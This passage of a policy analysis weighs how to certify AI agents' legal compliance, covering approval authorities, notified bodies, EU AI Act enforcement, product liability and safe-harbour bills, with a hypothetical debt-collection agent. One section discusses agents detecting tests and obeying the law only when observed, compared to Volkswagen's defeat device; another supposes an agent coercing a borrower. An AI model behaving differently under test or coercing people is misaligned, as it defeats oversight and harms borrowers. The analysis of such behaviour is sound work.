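O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an approval regime would harm personal liberty as well as innovation. A person who writes a program to manage their own emails would need the state's permission to run it. An authority could also refuse an agent for reasons that have little to do with ordinary crime. China's list of risks includes content that conflicts with "core socialist values", alongside discrimination and copyright infringement. A more open-ended legal standard makes it easier for the authority to suppress software or speech that the government dislikes by withholding approval.

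A narrower mandate would answer much of this objection. It could cover only agents that companies sell for named high-stakes uses, with exemptions for personal use and research. The authority could refuse approval only when an agent fails a listed duty, and applicants should be able to appeal to a court. These limits protect liberty well in countries with independent courts, but much less well elsewhere.

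The approving authority may also have a conflict of interest when the state itself wants to use the agent. If a ministry approves surveillance software for the police, both may answer to the same government, and both may want the software in use quickly. This is a problem for a proposal like O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan's, which starts with AI agents used by government.

Leaving the review to a private body would not necessarily solve this, since the state can be a very large customer. It would be better to move approval outside the executive. The legislature could give the task to a body that reports to it, as national audit offices do in many countries, and specify the test method in law. For EU institutions, the AI Act already uses the European Data Protection Supervisor in this way for some biometric systems. The main weakness is secrecy, because an intelligence agency will resist publishing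 how its AI agents failed. The approving body would at least need security-cleared staff and the power to report failures to a legislative committee.

### Passing the test and breaking the law afterwards

Volkswagen's diesel cars had government approval in both Europe and the United States. Their software detected official emissions tests, partly because the wheels turned while the steering wheel stayed still. It ran the emissions controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

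The regulators had tested the wrong situation, using a procedure so predictable that a few lines of code could identify it. The EU later added emissions tests on real roads, which are much harder for software to recognise.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software on purpose, but an AI agent might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. If a developer trains an agent mostly in situations that look like tests, the agent may learn to follow the law only in those situations. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer models more often said they were being tested.

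A test can be unreliable even if the agent recognises only some of the cases as simulated. For example, if an authority simulates 600 borrowers and its reviewers detect every breach, a debt-collection agent that harasses one borrower in 100 has only a 0.2% chance of passing with no breaches found. If the agent recognises nine in ten of the borrowers as simulated and treats those well, its chance rises to 55%.

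Hernandez Delgado (2025) raises a more basic doubt about whether anyone can build lasting legal compliance into an AI system. An agent may follow the law on the day of its test and stop after further training, a change of instructions or months of unusual conversations. The approval test would still be useful, since an agent that breaks the law even under observation should not go on sale. But if compliance may not last, a one-off approval is a poor guide to an agent's conduct a year later. Approvals should therefore expire, and the authority should keep testing agents after approving them.

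The authority can make its later tests hard to recognise by placing a few invented borrowers among a lender's real ones. The agent would see an ordinary account and debt, and a phone number that someone answers. Neither this method nor random sampling of real contacts works before deployment unless the mandate allows a supervised pilot, so a strict approval authority still needs powers over agents already in use.

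### An authorisation for the debt-collection agent

An approval under the sample requirement for debt-collection agents could take the form of a public register entry like this one, in which the figures are again illustrative:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | The tested version, with its underlying model and standard instructions |
| Responsible company | The provider, with a named manager who answers for the information in the application |
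| Limits | Consumers in one country; email, text messages and phone calls in two languages; only the lender instructions in the approved file |
| Condition | The agent may mention help from relatives once per borrower and may not repeat the suggestion |
| Changes allowed in advance | New message templates, after the provider has rerun the contact-point test |
| Changes that need approval | A new underlying model, language or country |
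| Checks in use | Monthly logs from lenders, and invented borrowers whom the authority controls |
| Normal threshold for suspension | More than 34 missing contact points in a month, or one confirmed case of serious harassment |
| Expiry | Two years after the grant |

The condition about relatives would have settled the disagreement among the notified body's reviewers over the borrower who had lost her job. The authority might have made the condition too strict or too lenient, but it is public, so a lender or a debt charity can ask a court to review it.

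The threshold of 34 assumes 200,000 contacts a month and breaches that occur independently. An agent exactly at the tolerated rate would exceed the threshold by chance about once in 55 years. An agent at twice that rate would exceed it in about four months out of five. The authority should be able to act below the threshold when the breaches have a common cause, such as a broken template, because waiting until the end of the month would leave thousands of borrowers without a contact point.

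## What a certificate is worth when a certified agent breaks the law

Suppose the debt-collection agent has passed its assessment and now deals with 50,000 borrowers. One of them writes that her employer paid her late. The agent replies that it will call her employer and reveal her debt unless she pays by Friday. She pays with her rent money, her landlord charges her a late fee, and a few weeks later a doctor diagnoses her with an anxiety disorder.

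The threat is coercion, which is unlawful whether or not the agent is certified. Whether the threat also makes the agent non-conforming is a separate question, which affects what the authority can order and how easily the borrower can win compensation.

### A tolerated breach or a non-conforming agent

The sample requirement is clear about missing contact points: a conforming agent may omit one in 10,000 contacts, so a single omission doesn't show that an agent fails to conform. The requirement is ambiguous about coercion, because clause 3 bans it outright, but under clause 5 an agent fails only if two of the three reviewers find a breach in the same history, out of 600 chosen at random.

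The provider could argue that clause 5 defines conformity, so an agent that passed the review conforms even if it threatens someone outside the sample. The borrower could argue that clause 5 only describes how assessors look for breaches, and that any proven threat violates clause 3. Both readings are plausible, so the drafter should state in the text which one applies.

| Wording | What one proven threat means |
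|---|---|
| The agent does not coerce borrowers | The agent does not conform |
| The agent coerces no more than one borrower in 5,000 | Very little, until the authority has estimated the rate |
| The agent passes a review of 600 random histories | Nothing, unless the agent fails a repeat of the review |
| The provider designs the agent not to coerce borrowers | Some evidence of a design fault, which the provider can try to rebut |

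A flat ban is simple, but no provider can guarantee that its agent will never make a threat, so nearly every provider would eventually be selling a non-conforming product. A tolerated rate avoids this but takes a lot of work to check. To be 95% confident that an agent coerces fewer than one borrower in 5,000, reviewers would have to read about 15,000 histories without finding a breach. If three reviewers each read every history, at ten minutes per history, the review would take 7,500 hours of their combined time.

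Investigators would probably do better to ask why the agent made the threat. They can restore the agent's earlier version and replay the conversation 100 times, which they couldn't do with a human collector. If the threat recurs in 30 of the replays, the agent regularly responds this way to a particular situation. If one borrower in 600 mentions late wages, about one history in 2,000 will contain the threat, or 25 among the 50,000 borrowers. An agent with this fault would still have had a 74% chance of passing the original review, even if the reviewers recognised every threat they read.

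A mandate could therefore treat the agent as non-conforming if a proven threat recurs in any of 100 replays of the conversation. If the threat never recurs, the authority can be 95% confident that the agent makes it in fewer than 3% of such conversations, and can treat it as a tolerated breach. The number of replays is illustrative, and the method works only if somebody has kept the model version, the lender's instructions and the account data. If the agent runs on another company's model, that company may already have retired the old version.

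### What the authority can do about it

Few of the EU AI Act's enforcement powers cover this agent at present, because debt collection is not a high-risk use. Under the Act's recitals, the procedure for systems that present a risk applies to high-risk systems, prohibited systems, and systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. The threat might count as a prohibited exploitation of someone's economic situation, but the authority would have to establish that. The rest of this example assumes that the legality mandate lets the authority use the Act's powers against the agent.

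The authority first has to find out about the threat. Under Article 73, in the text adopted in 2024, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A provider could argue that one threatening message doesn't qualify, so a mandate should list coercion as a reportable incident. The provider must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the cause. This protects the replay test, since a hasty repair could destroy the evidence.

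Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk checks it against all the Act's requirements. If the system fails, the authority orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too.

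Although short for product law, these deadlines are long for software. If the provider takes 15 days to report and three weeks to correct the fault, the agent makes about 240,000 more contacts, not counting those it makes during the evaluation. A mandate should let the authority order an interim fix, such as blocking any mention of employers, while it investigates.

The evaluation may also find that the agent conforms, for instance because the mandate tolerates a certain rate of violations and the agent stays below it. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, if a high-risk system complies with the Act but "nevertheless presents a risk" to health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests, the authority must consult the national body that protects fundamental rights and then require the company responsible to remove the risk. The provider must correct every affected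 system it has made available in the EU, so a threat to one lender's customer leads to a correction for every lender using the agent. The member state informs the Commission, which decides whether the measure is justified.

A legality mandate with tolerated rates needs a rule like this one. Without it, the provider could respond to evidence of 25 threats by pointing out that the law allows them. Providers can never be sure they have done enough, and they may object to that. But an order under Article 82 tells the provider to fix a known problem, which a careful company would do anyway. It is not a finding that the provider broke the Act's requirements.

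Article 82 may already be the Act's most useful tool against unlawful conduct by high-risk agents, since the Act's requirements do not include obeying the law. If a recruitment agent met all the requirements but began threatening applicants, an authority could use Article 82 to stop it. If the agent stole a competitor's candidate list, Article 82 would be harder to use, because the theft mainly harms one company and the authority would have to show a risk to a public interest.

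### What happens to the declaration, certificate or approval

| Route | The agent does not conform | The agent conforms but presents a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The provider must correct or withdraw the agent and update its declaration | The declaration stands, and the provider carries out the authority's order |
| Notified body | The body suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate unless the provider fixes the fault in time | The certificate stands, but the body may have to assess the fix |
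| Government pre-approval | The authority can suspend, change or withdraw its approval | The terms of the approval decide (a British minister can suspend a car's authorisation after one infraction) |

Under self-assessment, no outside body issued the declaration, so nobody can revoke it, and the market surveillance authority acts against the product instead. When a notified body has issued a certificate, it and the authority may disagree. The certificate does not bind the authority, which can order the agent off the market while the certificate is still valid. The Act requires the provider to inform the notified body of a non-conforming system that presents a risk, but a mandate should also require the authority to send its findings to the notified body directly, so that the body does not have to rely on the company with the most to lose from reporting the fault.

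A provider that retrains its agent to stop making threats has changed the product, and may need a new assessment before releasing the safer version. Meanwhile, the old version would keep contacting borrowers. An authority that orders a repair should be able to let the provider release the repaired agent immediately and complete the full assessment afterward.

### Who compensates the borrower

A declaration or certificate under the AI Act gives no immunity from civil claims. The borrower can seek compensation from the provider that built the agent and from the lender that used it.

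She may be able to use the Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, against the provider. Nannini and colleagues list it among the laws for providers of agents. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Article 10 requires a court to presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of harm she suffered. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

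Three obstacles remain for the borrower:

- The provider will argue that the ban on coercion protects people's finances and freedom of choice, and is not a product safety requirement. The legislature could prevent this dispute by stating that the ban also protects mental health.
- The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so her anxiety disorder qualifies, but the landlord's late fee is a purely financial loss and does not qualify by itself. Most coerced borrowers will have lost only money or sleep.
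- She has to prove a breach of the requirement itself. If the requirement is a flat ban, the message is enough. If it is a tolerated rate, one threat does not show a breach, and she must prove the defect without this presumption.

The wording of the requirement therefore determines who bears the burden of proof in court, and a drafter choosing a tolerated rate could easily overlook this. One solution is to apply the rate only to market access and keep the flat ban for civil claims.

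A conforming product can still be defective, so conformity doesn't protect the provider from liability, though a court can consider safety requirements when it decides whether the product is defective. The provider escapes liability if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, but that defense wouldn't cover an agent that threatened someone, because no law would have required the threat. Once the claim is plausible, the court can also order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the provider refuses. A self-assessment file that no official ever requested may therefore be scrutinized for the first time during a lawsuit.

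The directive does not normally make the lender liable, because the lender only uses the agent. Her claim against the lender therefore depends on national law. Where liability requires fault, the lender can present the certificate as evidence that it chose the agent carefully. The certificate helps much less if the lender kept using the agent after receiving similar complaints. Careful choice is irrelevant if liability is strict. In California, AB 316 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Metaverse Law explains.

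A legality mandate could treat certification as the GDPR does. Certification does not change a company's responsibility (Article 42(4)), but an authority may take it into account when setting a fine. People harmed by the company keep their full claims.

Advocates of law-following AI also want to keep civil claims available. O'Keefe and colleagues report a proposal from a Cambridge workshop to hold a developer to a lower standard of care the more reasonably its AI had behaved. A certificate would count for little under that rule, because the court would look at what the agent did in the case before it.

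### Should assessment bring protection from liability?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. The best-documented dispute about safe harbours for assessed AI is over California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. Its March 2025 version would have let private organisations, designated by the state's Attorney General, certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

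Supporters argue that voluntary assessment needs a reward. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, makes the same case for a later scheme in Connecticut, arguing that help in litigation gives companies a market incentive to have their products verified. A group of academics and civil society experts backed SB 813 on the grounds that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies, while independent experts could keep their standards up to date. Fathom had an interest in the outcome because it considered itself one of the few organisations likely to qualify as a certifier.

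The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2025), gives the opposing case. It describes a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified driving system and puts it on the road anyway. If the car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, since knowing about them might make its conduct intentional. Certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards.

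The Consumer Attorneys of California added that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, so a company that deserves protection doesn't need a special defence. Industry groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective meaning.

The critics seem to have the better argument where there is a legality mandate. The case for a reward assumes that companies can skip the assessment, but under a mandate they cannot sell the agent without it. A complete defence would also defeat the mandate's purpose, because the law would stop protecting people from an agent once somebody had certified that the agent obeys the law.

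For debt collection, a safe harbour would also be a weak incentive. Suppose a court would award each of the 25 threatened borrowers €2,000. If all of them sued, the provider would face €50,000 in claims and would readily spend €20,000 on a repair. If only one in ten sued, it would expect to pay about €5,000 and might not fix the fault. Protection from those claims would also be worth only €5,000, or less than €17 for each of the 300 hours that three reviewers need to read 600 histories. The figures are invented, but where victims rarely sue, a provider has little reason to fear liability or seek protection from it. Both sides' arguments are much stronger for an insulin pump, where a single claim could be enormous.

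### What legislatures have done

Lawmakers in California gradually removed the safe harbour. In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The bill did not pass that year, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Under the version that became law in September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The law does not require any company to have an audit.

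An intermediate version of the bill came close to certifying that AI systems comply with the law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a state commission that would have published a "minimum compliance standard" for judging whether an AI system meets the requirements of state law. The final Act has no such standard, and its audits cover only a company's internal controls, which are much easier to check than the system's conduct.

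Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15*, enacted in May 2026, created a pilot scheme under which up to five organisations may verify AI models from July 2027 until June 2030. A company can use the verification as evidence in private suits over injury or property damage, but only for the risks it covers, and never against the state. According to Fathom, the General Assembly then passed similar provisions in another bill, HB 5222.

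Ohio's HB 628 is much more generous to companies. It would create a presumption against liability for verified AI (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). To overcome it, a claimant would need clear and convincing evidence that the defendant committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct, such as recklessness or hiding a newly found risk from the verifier, and that this caused the injury. A provider that found a risk and didn't tell the verifier would lose its protection, but might have kept it by never looking for risks. The verifier could prevent this by making regular monitoring a condition of verification.

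| Measure | Effect of an outside assessment on a claim | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Dropped in April 2025 |
| California SB 813, April 2025 | Presumption of due care, which contrary evidence can overcome | Did not pass in 2025 |
| California SB 813, final version | Relevant but not conclusive | Law since September 2026 |
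| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Admissible in some private suits, unless the company was reckless, misled the verifier or ignored required corrections | Pilot due to start in July 2027 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Presumption against liability, which only proof of listed misconduct can overcome | Sent to committee in February 2026 |

Other bills would protect developers without any outside assessment. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Developers would qualify by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, or by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. Meeting those requirements brings no such immunity in the EU. Munis (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic backed a rival one. SB3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments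 Committee in May 2026 without a vote of the full chamber. The federal RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers whose AI is used by licensed professionals such as doctors, and went to a U.S. Senate committee in June 2025, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

The Ohio and Connecticut schemes also treat the assessor differently after a verified system causes harm. In Ohio the Attorney General would have to revoke the verifier's licence if the system caused a material harm of the type the verifier was licensed to prevent, though the verifier might get a chance to fix the problem. In Connecticut the commissioner may withdraw approval over such a harm only if it reflects a material deficiency in the verifier's methods. The Connecticut rule suits a legality mandate better. Even a well-tested agent will occasionally break the law, and few competent assessors would take the work if they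 could lose their licence over one serious breach.

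## Choosing a route: costs, errors and kinds of legal duty

Checking an agent before deployment is worthwhile only if it prevents harm that the threat of lawsuits would not. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors for choosing between liability after harm occurs and regulation beforehand. Liability works better when companies know more than the authorities about their own risks. It is also cheaper to run, because courts deal only with cases where someone claims harm, while a regulator has to check everyone. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when its victims are unlikely to sue.

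Shavell's companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), models the same choice mathematically. In simplified form, the amount a company expects to pay is the harm or its total assets, whichever is smaller, multiplied by the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose a start-up has €3 million in assets, its agent would do €50 million of harm, and the chance of a lawsuit is one in two. The start-up expects to pay €1.5 million, so it has no financial reason to spend €2 million on a repair that would prevent all of the harm.

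Regulation, by contrast, falls short because the regulator has imperfect information about the risks. Shavell concludes that neither tool is always better and that using both is generally best.

Some agents probably need no assessment. If an agent that buys steel for a car factory breaks a contract, the supplier will notice and can recover its loss from a company able to pay. Lawsuits do much less to control a debt-collection agent, whose victims rarely sue, or an agent that freezes bank accounts for a tax authority, which may have immunity.

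### Five criteria

Shavell's factors help a legislature decide whether to require an assessment. To decide who should carry it out, the legislature also needs to know how precisely the law states the duty and whether competent assessors exist. The other three criteria are the severity of the harm, the ease of detecting it and the strength of liability.

| Criterion | Debt-collection agent | Tax authority's agent that freezes bank accounts |
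|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Distress and modest losses, some of which a lender can refund | A frozen account can bankrupt a business before anyone reviews the decision |
| Detection afterwards | Easy for missing contact points, hard for harassment | The owner notices immediately, but may be unable to tell whether the freeze was lawful |
| Liability | Weak, because few victims sue | Weak where the state has immunity |
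| Exactness of the duty | One rule that software can check and one open standard | Exact rules on notice and amounts, and open standards such as proportionality |
| Assessor capacity | Officials who handle complaints about human collectors | Few experts outside the tax authority itself |

Severe harm, poor detection and weak liability are reasons to involve someone other than the provider. But outside involvement can be useless if the duty is vague or there are too few assessors, however severe the harm.

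A legislature can estimate how many reviewers it needs. The review of 600 contact histories takes 300 hours of reading. If 40 debt-collection agents each need a new review three times a year, the reading takes 36,000 hours a year, or about 24 full-time reviewers working 1,500 hours each. One country could probably find that many, but it would be harder to find enough people who understand both tax enforcement and AI and do not work for the tax authority.

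The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used similar criteria when it rejected self-assessment for electrical equipment in workplaces (*Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, Federal Register, 2010). The European Commission had asked it to accept manufacturers' own declarations instead of certification by independent laboratories. Supporters of the proposal had pointed out that American manufacturers already certify their own cars and protective equipment.

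OSHA replied that a few large, well-known companies dominate the car industry, and recalls cost them a great deal. Electrical goods come from many manufacturers, some of them small, foreign and hard to pursue. Users can generally check protective equipment by looking at it, but they cannot judge the components inside an electrical appliance.

AI agents resemble the electrical goods in both respects. A few large companies supply the most advanced models, but any small company can build an agent on one of them. A borrower can see that a message lacks a contact point but can't see how the agent treats other borrowers.

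### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

Medical devices allow a rough comparison between notified bodies and a government authority. In the EU, a notified body certifies a high-risk device, while in the United States the FDA decides whether it may go on sale.

*Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes* (Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues, 2016) covers 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices that gained EU approval between 2005 and 2010. The United States also approved 206 of them. The researchers searched public databases for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

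| Where the device gained approval first | Devices | Devices with a safety alert or recall |
|---|---|---|
| EU, including 103 devices approved only there | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

The researchers then adjusted for time, type of device, regulatory pathway, company size and whether a device had approval only in the EU. The adjusted rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in the EU as for the American group. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.4 to 6.2, because only 11 devices in the American group had problems.

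The difference is large, but the type of reviewer may not be the cause. Manufacturers chose where to apply first, and they may have taken their riskier devices to Europe. Some may have given up on American approval after problems appeared in Europe, which would leave more of the failures in the EU group. The two systems also required different evidence, so a notified body applying American requirements might have done as well as the FDA. The EU has tightened its rules since these devices went on sale.

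Not every American approval involved a demanding review, either. Of the 206 American approvals covered in *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts*, a report from the cardiology news site TCTMD, only 21% went through the FDA's strictest procedure. Another 40% used a quicker one, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For devices approved in both the EU and the US, the median gap between the two approvals was one month under the quicker procedure and 36.3 months under the strictest.

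Other evidence is scarce. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review from 2012, found one direct comparison of European and American recalls. A consulting firm wrote that comparison with funding from AdvaMed, a trade association for device manufacturers, and it was not peer-reviewed. The review also describes researchers who asked manufacturers about 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain. Only four manufacturers supplied the information. A legality mandate should therefore require providers to publish breaches and corrections from the start, or nobody will be able to compare its routes later.

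### Self-declared and certified products

There seems to be no fair comparison of the safety of self-declared and certified products. OSHA noted that even commenters on the European proposal agreed that no such data existed in the EU or the United States.

The best-known recent study covers only products that showed no sign of outside assessment. In 2022 the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, commissioned tests of 120 CE-marked electrical products from shops in seven EU countries. Nemko's *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023) reports that 85 failed to meet the standards and 28 had dangerous faults. According to BMTA, a British association of testing laboratories, the share with dangerous faults had risen from 17% in a similar 2012 study to 23%.

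The TIC Council's members would gain business if the EU required more outside assessment. A laboratory with no ties to the council ran the tests, but member companies bought the products. Wennersten (2023), a certification manager at the testing company Intertek, says he bought 20 of them in four shops near Stockholm. Nemko, which calls the selection random, is also a testing company. More fundamentally, nobody ran the same tests on certified products, so the study cannot show how many of the 85 failures certification would have prevented.

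Public authorities, which don't sell certificates, have found similar problems. In a joint project that began in 2006, authorities from 15 EU countries tested 226 portable lamps, and 162 (72%) failed at least one technical requirement. But they had chosen lamps partly because of earlier problems, and they warned that the result was not a reliable estimate for the whole market. This study had no group of certified lamps for comparison either.

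OSHA therefore had to decide without good evidence. American law required it to show that any new system would give workers a high degree of protection, so the missing data counted against self-declaration. If the law had put the burden of proof on those defending outside certification, the same evidence might have led OSHA to the opposite decision. A legislature that writes a legality mandate will face the same shortage of evidence, and should decide who has to prove what before it compares the routes.

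OSHA also estimated that policing self-declared products would cost it about $360 million a year, compared with $1 million for supervising independent laboratories. The figures leave out the fees that manufacturers pay the laboratories, so they mostly show how much of the cost self-declaration moves from companies to the state. Self-assessment is cheap for the provider, but a state that relies on it needs a large inspectorate. OSHA's record suggested that most EU countries had fewer than ten inspectors for the electrical safety rules.

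### A formula for comparing the routes

The criteria can be combined into a rough estimate of what each route costs society per agent:

cost = K + q(1 − d)H + (1 − q)fB

- K is the cost of the assessment and the delay it causes.
- q is the share of agents that are bad, meaning that they would break the law more than the mandate allows.
- d is the chance that the assessment stops a bad agent.
- H is the harm a bad agent does if it gets through.
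- f is the chance that the assessment blocks a good agent.
- B is the benefit lost when that happens.

Every input below is an assumption chosen to show how the formula works. The share of bad agents, q, is 0.1 throughout.

| Assumption | Self-assessment | Notified body | Government approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | €50,000 | €200,000 | €600,000 |
| d | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| f | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

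For the debt-collection agent, assume H is €2 million and B is €1 million. Out of 100 such agents, ten are bad. Self-assessment stops three of them, and the other seven do €14 million of harm, or €140,000 for each of the 100 agents. Self-assessment also blocks 1% of the 90 good agents, which costs another €9,000 per agent. With the €50,000 for the assessment itself, the total is €199,000 per agent.

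For the tax authority's agent, we assume H is €50 million and B is €5 million. The table also includes the cost of requiring no assessment, which is q times H.

| Route | Debt-collection agent | Tax authority's agent |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | €200,000 | €5,000,000 |
| Self-assessment | €199,000 | €3,595,000 |
| Notified body | €325,000 | €2,425,000 |
| Government approval | €740,000 | €2,300,000 |

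Self-assessment is the cheapest route for debt collection, and government approval is the cheapest for tax enforcement. Self-assessment of the debt-collection agent saves only €1,000 compared with no assessment, so on these assumptions the EU AI Act's decision to leave debt collection outside its high-risk rules costs almost nothing.

The formula adds up costs that fall on different people. The provider pays for most of the assessment, while borrowers suffer the harassment. A legislature may reasonably care more about a euro taken from someone in debt than about a euro spent by a software company, and can reflect this by increasing H. Some people will object to putting any price on an unlawful act by the state. They could instead set a maximum acceptable chance that a bad agent passes the assessment, and choose the cheapest route that stays within that limit.

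### What would change the ranking

For debt collection, self-assessment stays cheaper than a notified body unless H exceeds €6.2 million or q, the share of agents that are bad, exceeds about 30%, with the other inputs unchanged in each case. The only available figures on q concern other products and come from interested parties. The American testing company UL told OSHA that at least 20% of the products submitted to it would probably have gone on sale with faults without its review. The European Commission objected that manufacturers often submit prototypes, which they would also test and correct under self-assessment.

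The case for government approval of the tax agent is much less secure, because it is only €125,000 cheaper than using a notified body. If the authority stopped 70% of bad agents instead of 75%, the cost of government approval would rise to €2.55 million and the notified body would be cheaper. The notified body would also be cheaper if H were €40 million instead of €50 million. Nobody can estimate these inputs that precisely, so the formula supports outside involvement for the tax agent but can hardly determine whether a notified body or an authority should provide it.

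Repeated assessments also favour the notified body. If a new model required a second full assessment and nothing else changed, government approval would cost €2.9 million and a notified body €2.625 million. Bisconti and Galisai warn that repeated full evaluation can be prohibitively expensive. They suggest that standards should distinguish between what a provider can monitor continuously, what needs periodic testing and which changes require a new assessment. An approval authority would need to adopt a similar distinction to keep its advantage.

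Better monitoring after deployment can make an assessment unnecessary. Suppose a faulty debt-collection agent does €100,000 of harm a month for 20 months, causing the €2 million of harm assumed above. If monitoring stopped it after five months, H would fall to €500,000. Skipping assessment would then cost €50,000 per agent, compared with €94,000 for self-assessment. The monitoring has to cost less than it saves, but software can check contact points in live messages cheaply. Monitoring would help less with the tax agent, because an unlawful freeze may ruin a business within days.

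The formula also treats q as fixed, although a provider that expects a strict review may build a better agent. If the prospect of a notified body's review halved q to 0.05, the cost for the tax agent would fall to about €1.44 million. For debt collection it would fall only to €287,500, which is still more than self-assessment costs. A strict review can therefore justify its cost by leading providers to build better agents, but mainly when the possible harm is large.

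### When the law is too unclear

The results depend heavily on the assumption that outside assessors recognise more bad agents than providers do. This is plausible when a provider might be tempted to ignore a rule, but less so when nobody knows what the law requires. Suppose the tax agent may freeze an account only if doing so is "proportionate", and no court or regulator has explained what that means for an automated freeze. The provider, a notified body and an authority may all be guessing.

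If each of them stops only 30% of bad agents, and the other assumptions stay the same, the costs are as follows:

| Route | Debt-collection agent | Tax authority's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | €199,000 | €3,595,000 |
| Notified body | €385,000 | €3,925,000 |
| Government approval | €830,000 | €4,550,000 |

The stricter routes now let through just as many bad agents as self-assessment does, while their assessments cost more and they block more good agents. For the tax agent, government approval costs €955,000 more than self-assessment even though the possible harm is as large as before, so the severity of harm alone cannot justify a stricter route.

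A legislature in this position should spend the money on clarifying the law first. If official guidance raised a notified body's success rate with the tax agent from 30% to 60%, it would prevent €1.5 million of harm for every agent assessed. Later providers could also use the guidance when designing their agents. An approval authority could provide much of this guidance by publishing the reasons for its decisions.

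Unclear law is also a reason to limit what an agent may do. The tax authority could let its agent recommend a freeze and leave the decision to an official, at least until courts have ruled on enough cases. This would reduce H without anyone having to predict how a court would define proportionality. This arrangement works only if the official has the time and information to disagree with the agent.

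Regulators can test whether outside assessors do better. They could prepare 40 agents with known faults, mix them with sound ones and give the same set to providers' testers and to a notified body, without revealing which are which. If the testers caught 12 of the faulty agents and the notified body caught 24, a difference that large would rarely arise by chance. Regulators could estimate f in the same way from the results for the sound agents.

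To prepare the test, the regulator's lawyers would have to agree on which agents break the law. If they could not, the duty would be too unclear for an outside assessor to add much, and the regulator would learn this before making anyone pay for an assessment.

### Splitting the duties between routes

Choosing one route for a whole agent wastes effort, because most agents have several kinds of duty. A mandate could leave countable rules to self-assessment against a standard, send open duties to outside reviewers, and require government approval for coercive state powers. The approving body should be independent of the agency that uses the agent.

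| Duty | How an assessor finds a breach | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Include a contact point in every message and call | Software searches the transcripts | Self-assessment |
| State the amount owed correctly | Software compares the message with the account | Self-assessment |
| Do not mislead the borrower | A person reads the whole conversation | Outside review |
| Do not harass, coerce or unduly influence the borrower | Reviewers read full contact histories | Outside review |
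| Freeze a bank account only when the law allows it | Officials check the agent's decisions and reasons against the law | Approval by an independent body |

This division fits the evidence better than sorting agents by field. An outside assessor adds little where software can do the counting and somebody occasionally checks the provider's records, but can add much more where a provider would be tempted to interpret an open duty in its own favour.

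The same formula applies to the scheme. For the debt-collection agent, assume that the provider spends €50,000 assessing the countable rules and an outside body spends €80,000 reviewing only the open duties. Assume also that together they stop 60% of bad agents, as a full outside review would, and block 4% of good ones. The cost is then €246,000, which is €79,000 less than a full review by a notified body but €47,000 more than self-assessment alone.

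So the mixed scheme fails its first test, at least for an agent with the assumed 200,000 contacts a month. It does better for larger agents because the cost of a review does not grow with the number of borrowers. If harm and benefit both rise in proportion to contacts, the mixed scheme becomes cheaper than self-assessment at about 485,000 contacts a month, and a full review by a notified body does so at 1.25 million. A mandate could therefore require outside review of open duties only above a certain number of contacts, and let smaller providers assess themselves.

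For debt collection, government approval is never cheaper than a notified body, however large the agent. For an agent like the one in the example, approval prevents on average €30,000 more harm than a notified body does but blocks €45,000 more in benefits, and both figures grow at the same rate with the agent's size. With these values of q, d and f, approval can be cheaper only if a bad agent would do more than three times as much harm as a good one does good. The assumed ratio is two for debt collection and ten for tax enforcement. This higher ratio is a better reason than the system's size to reserve approval for coercive powers.

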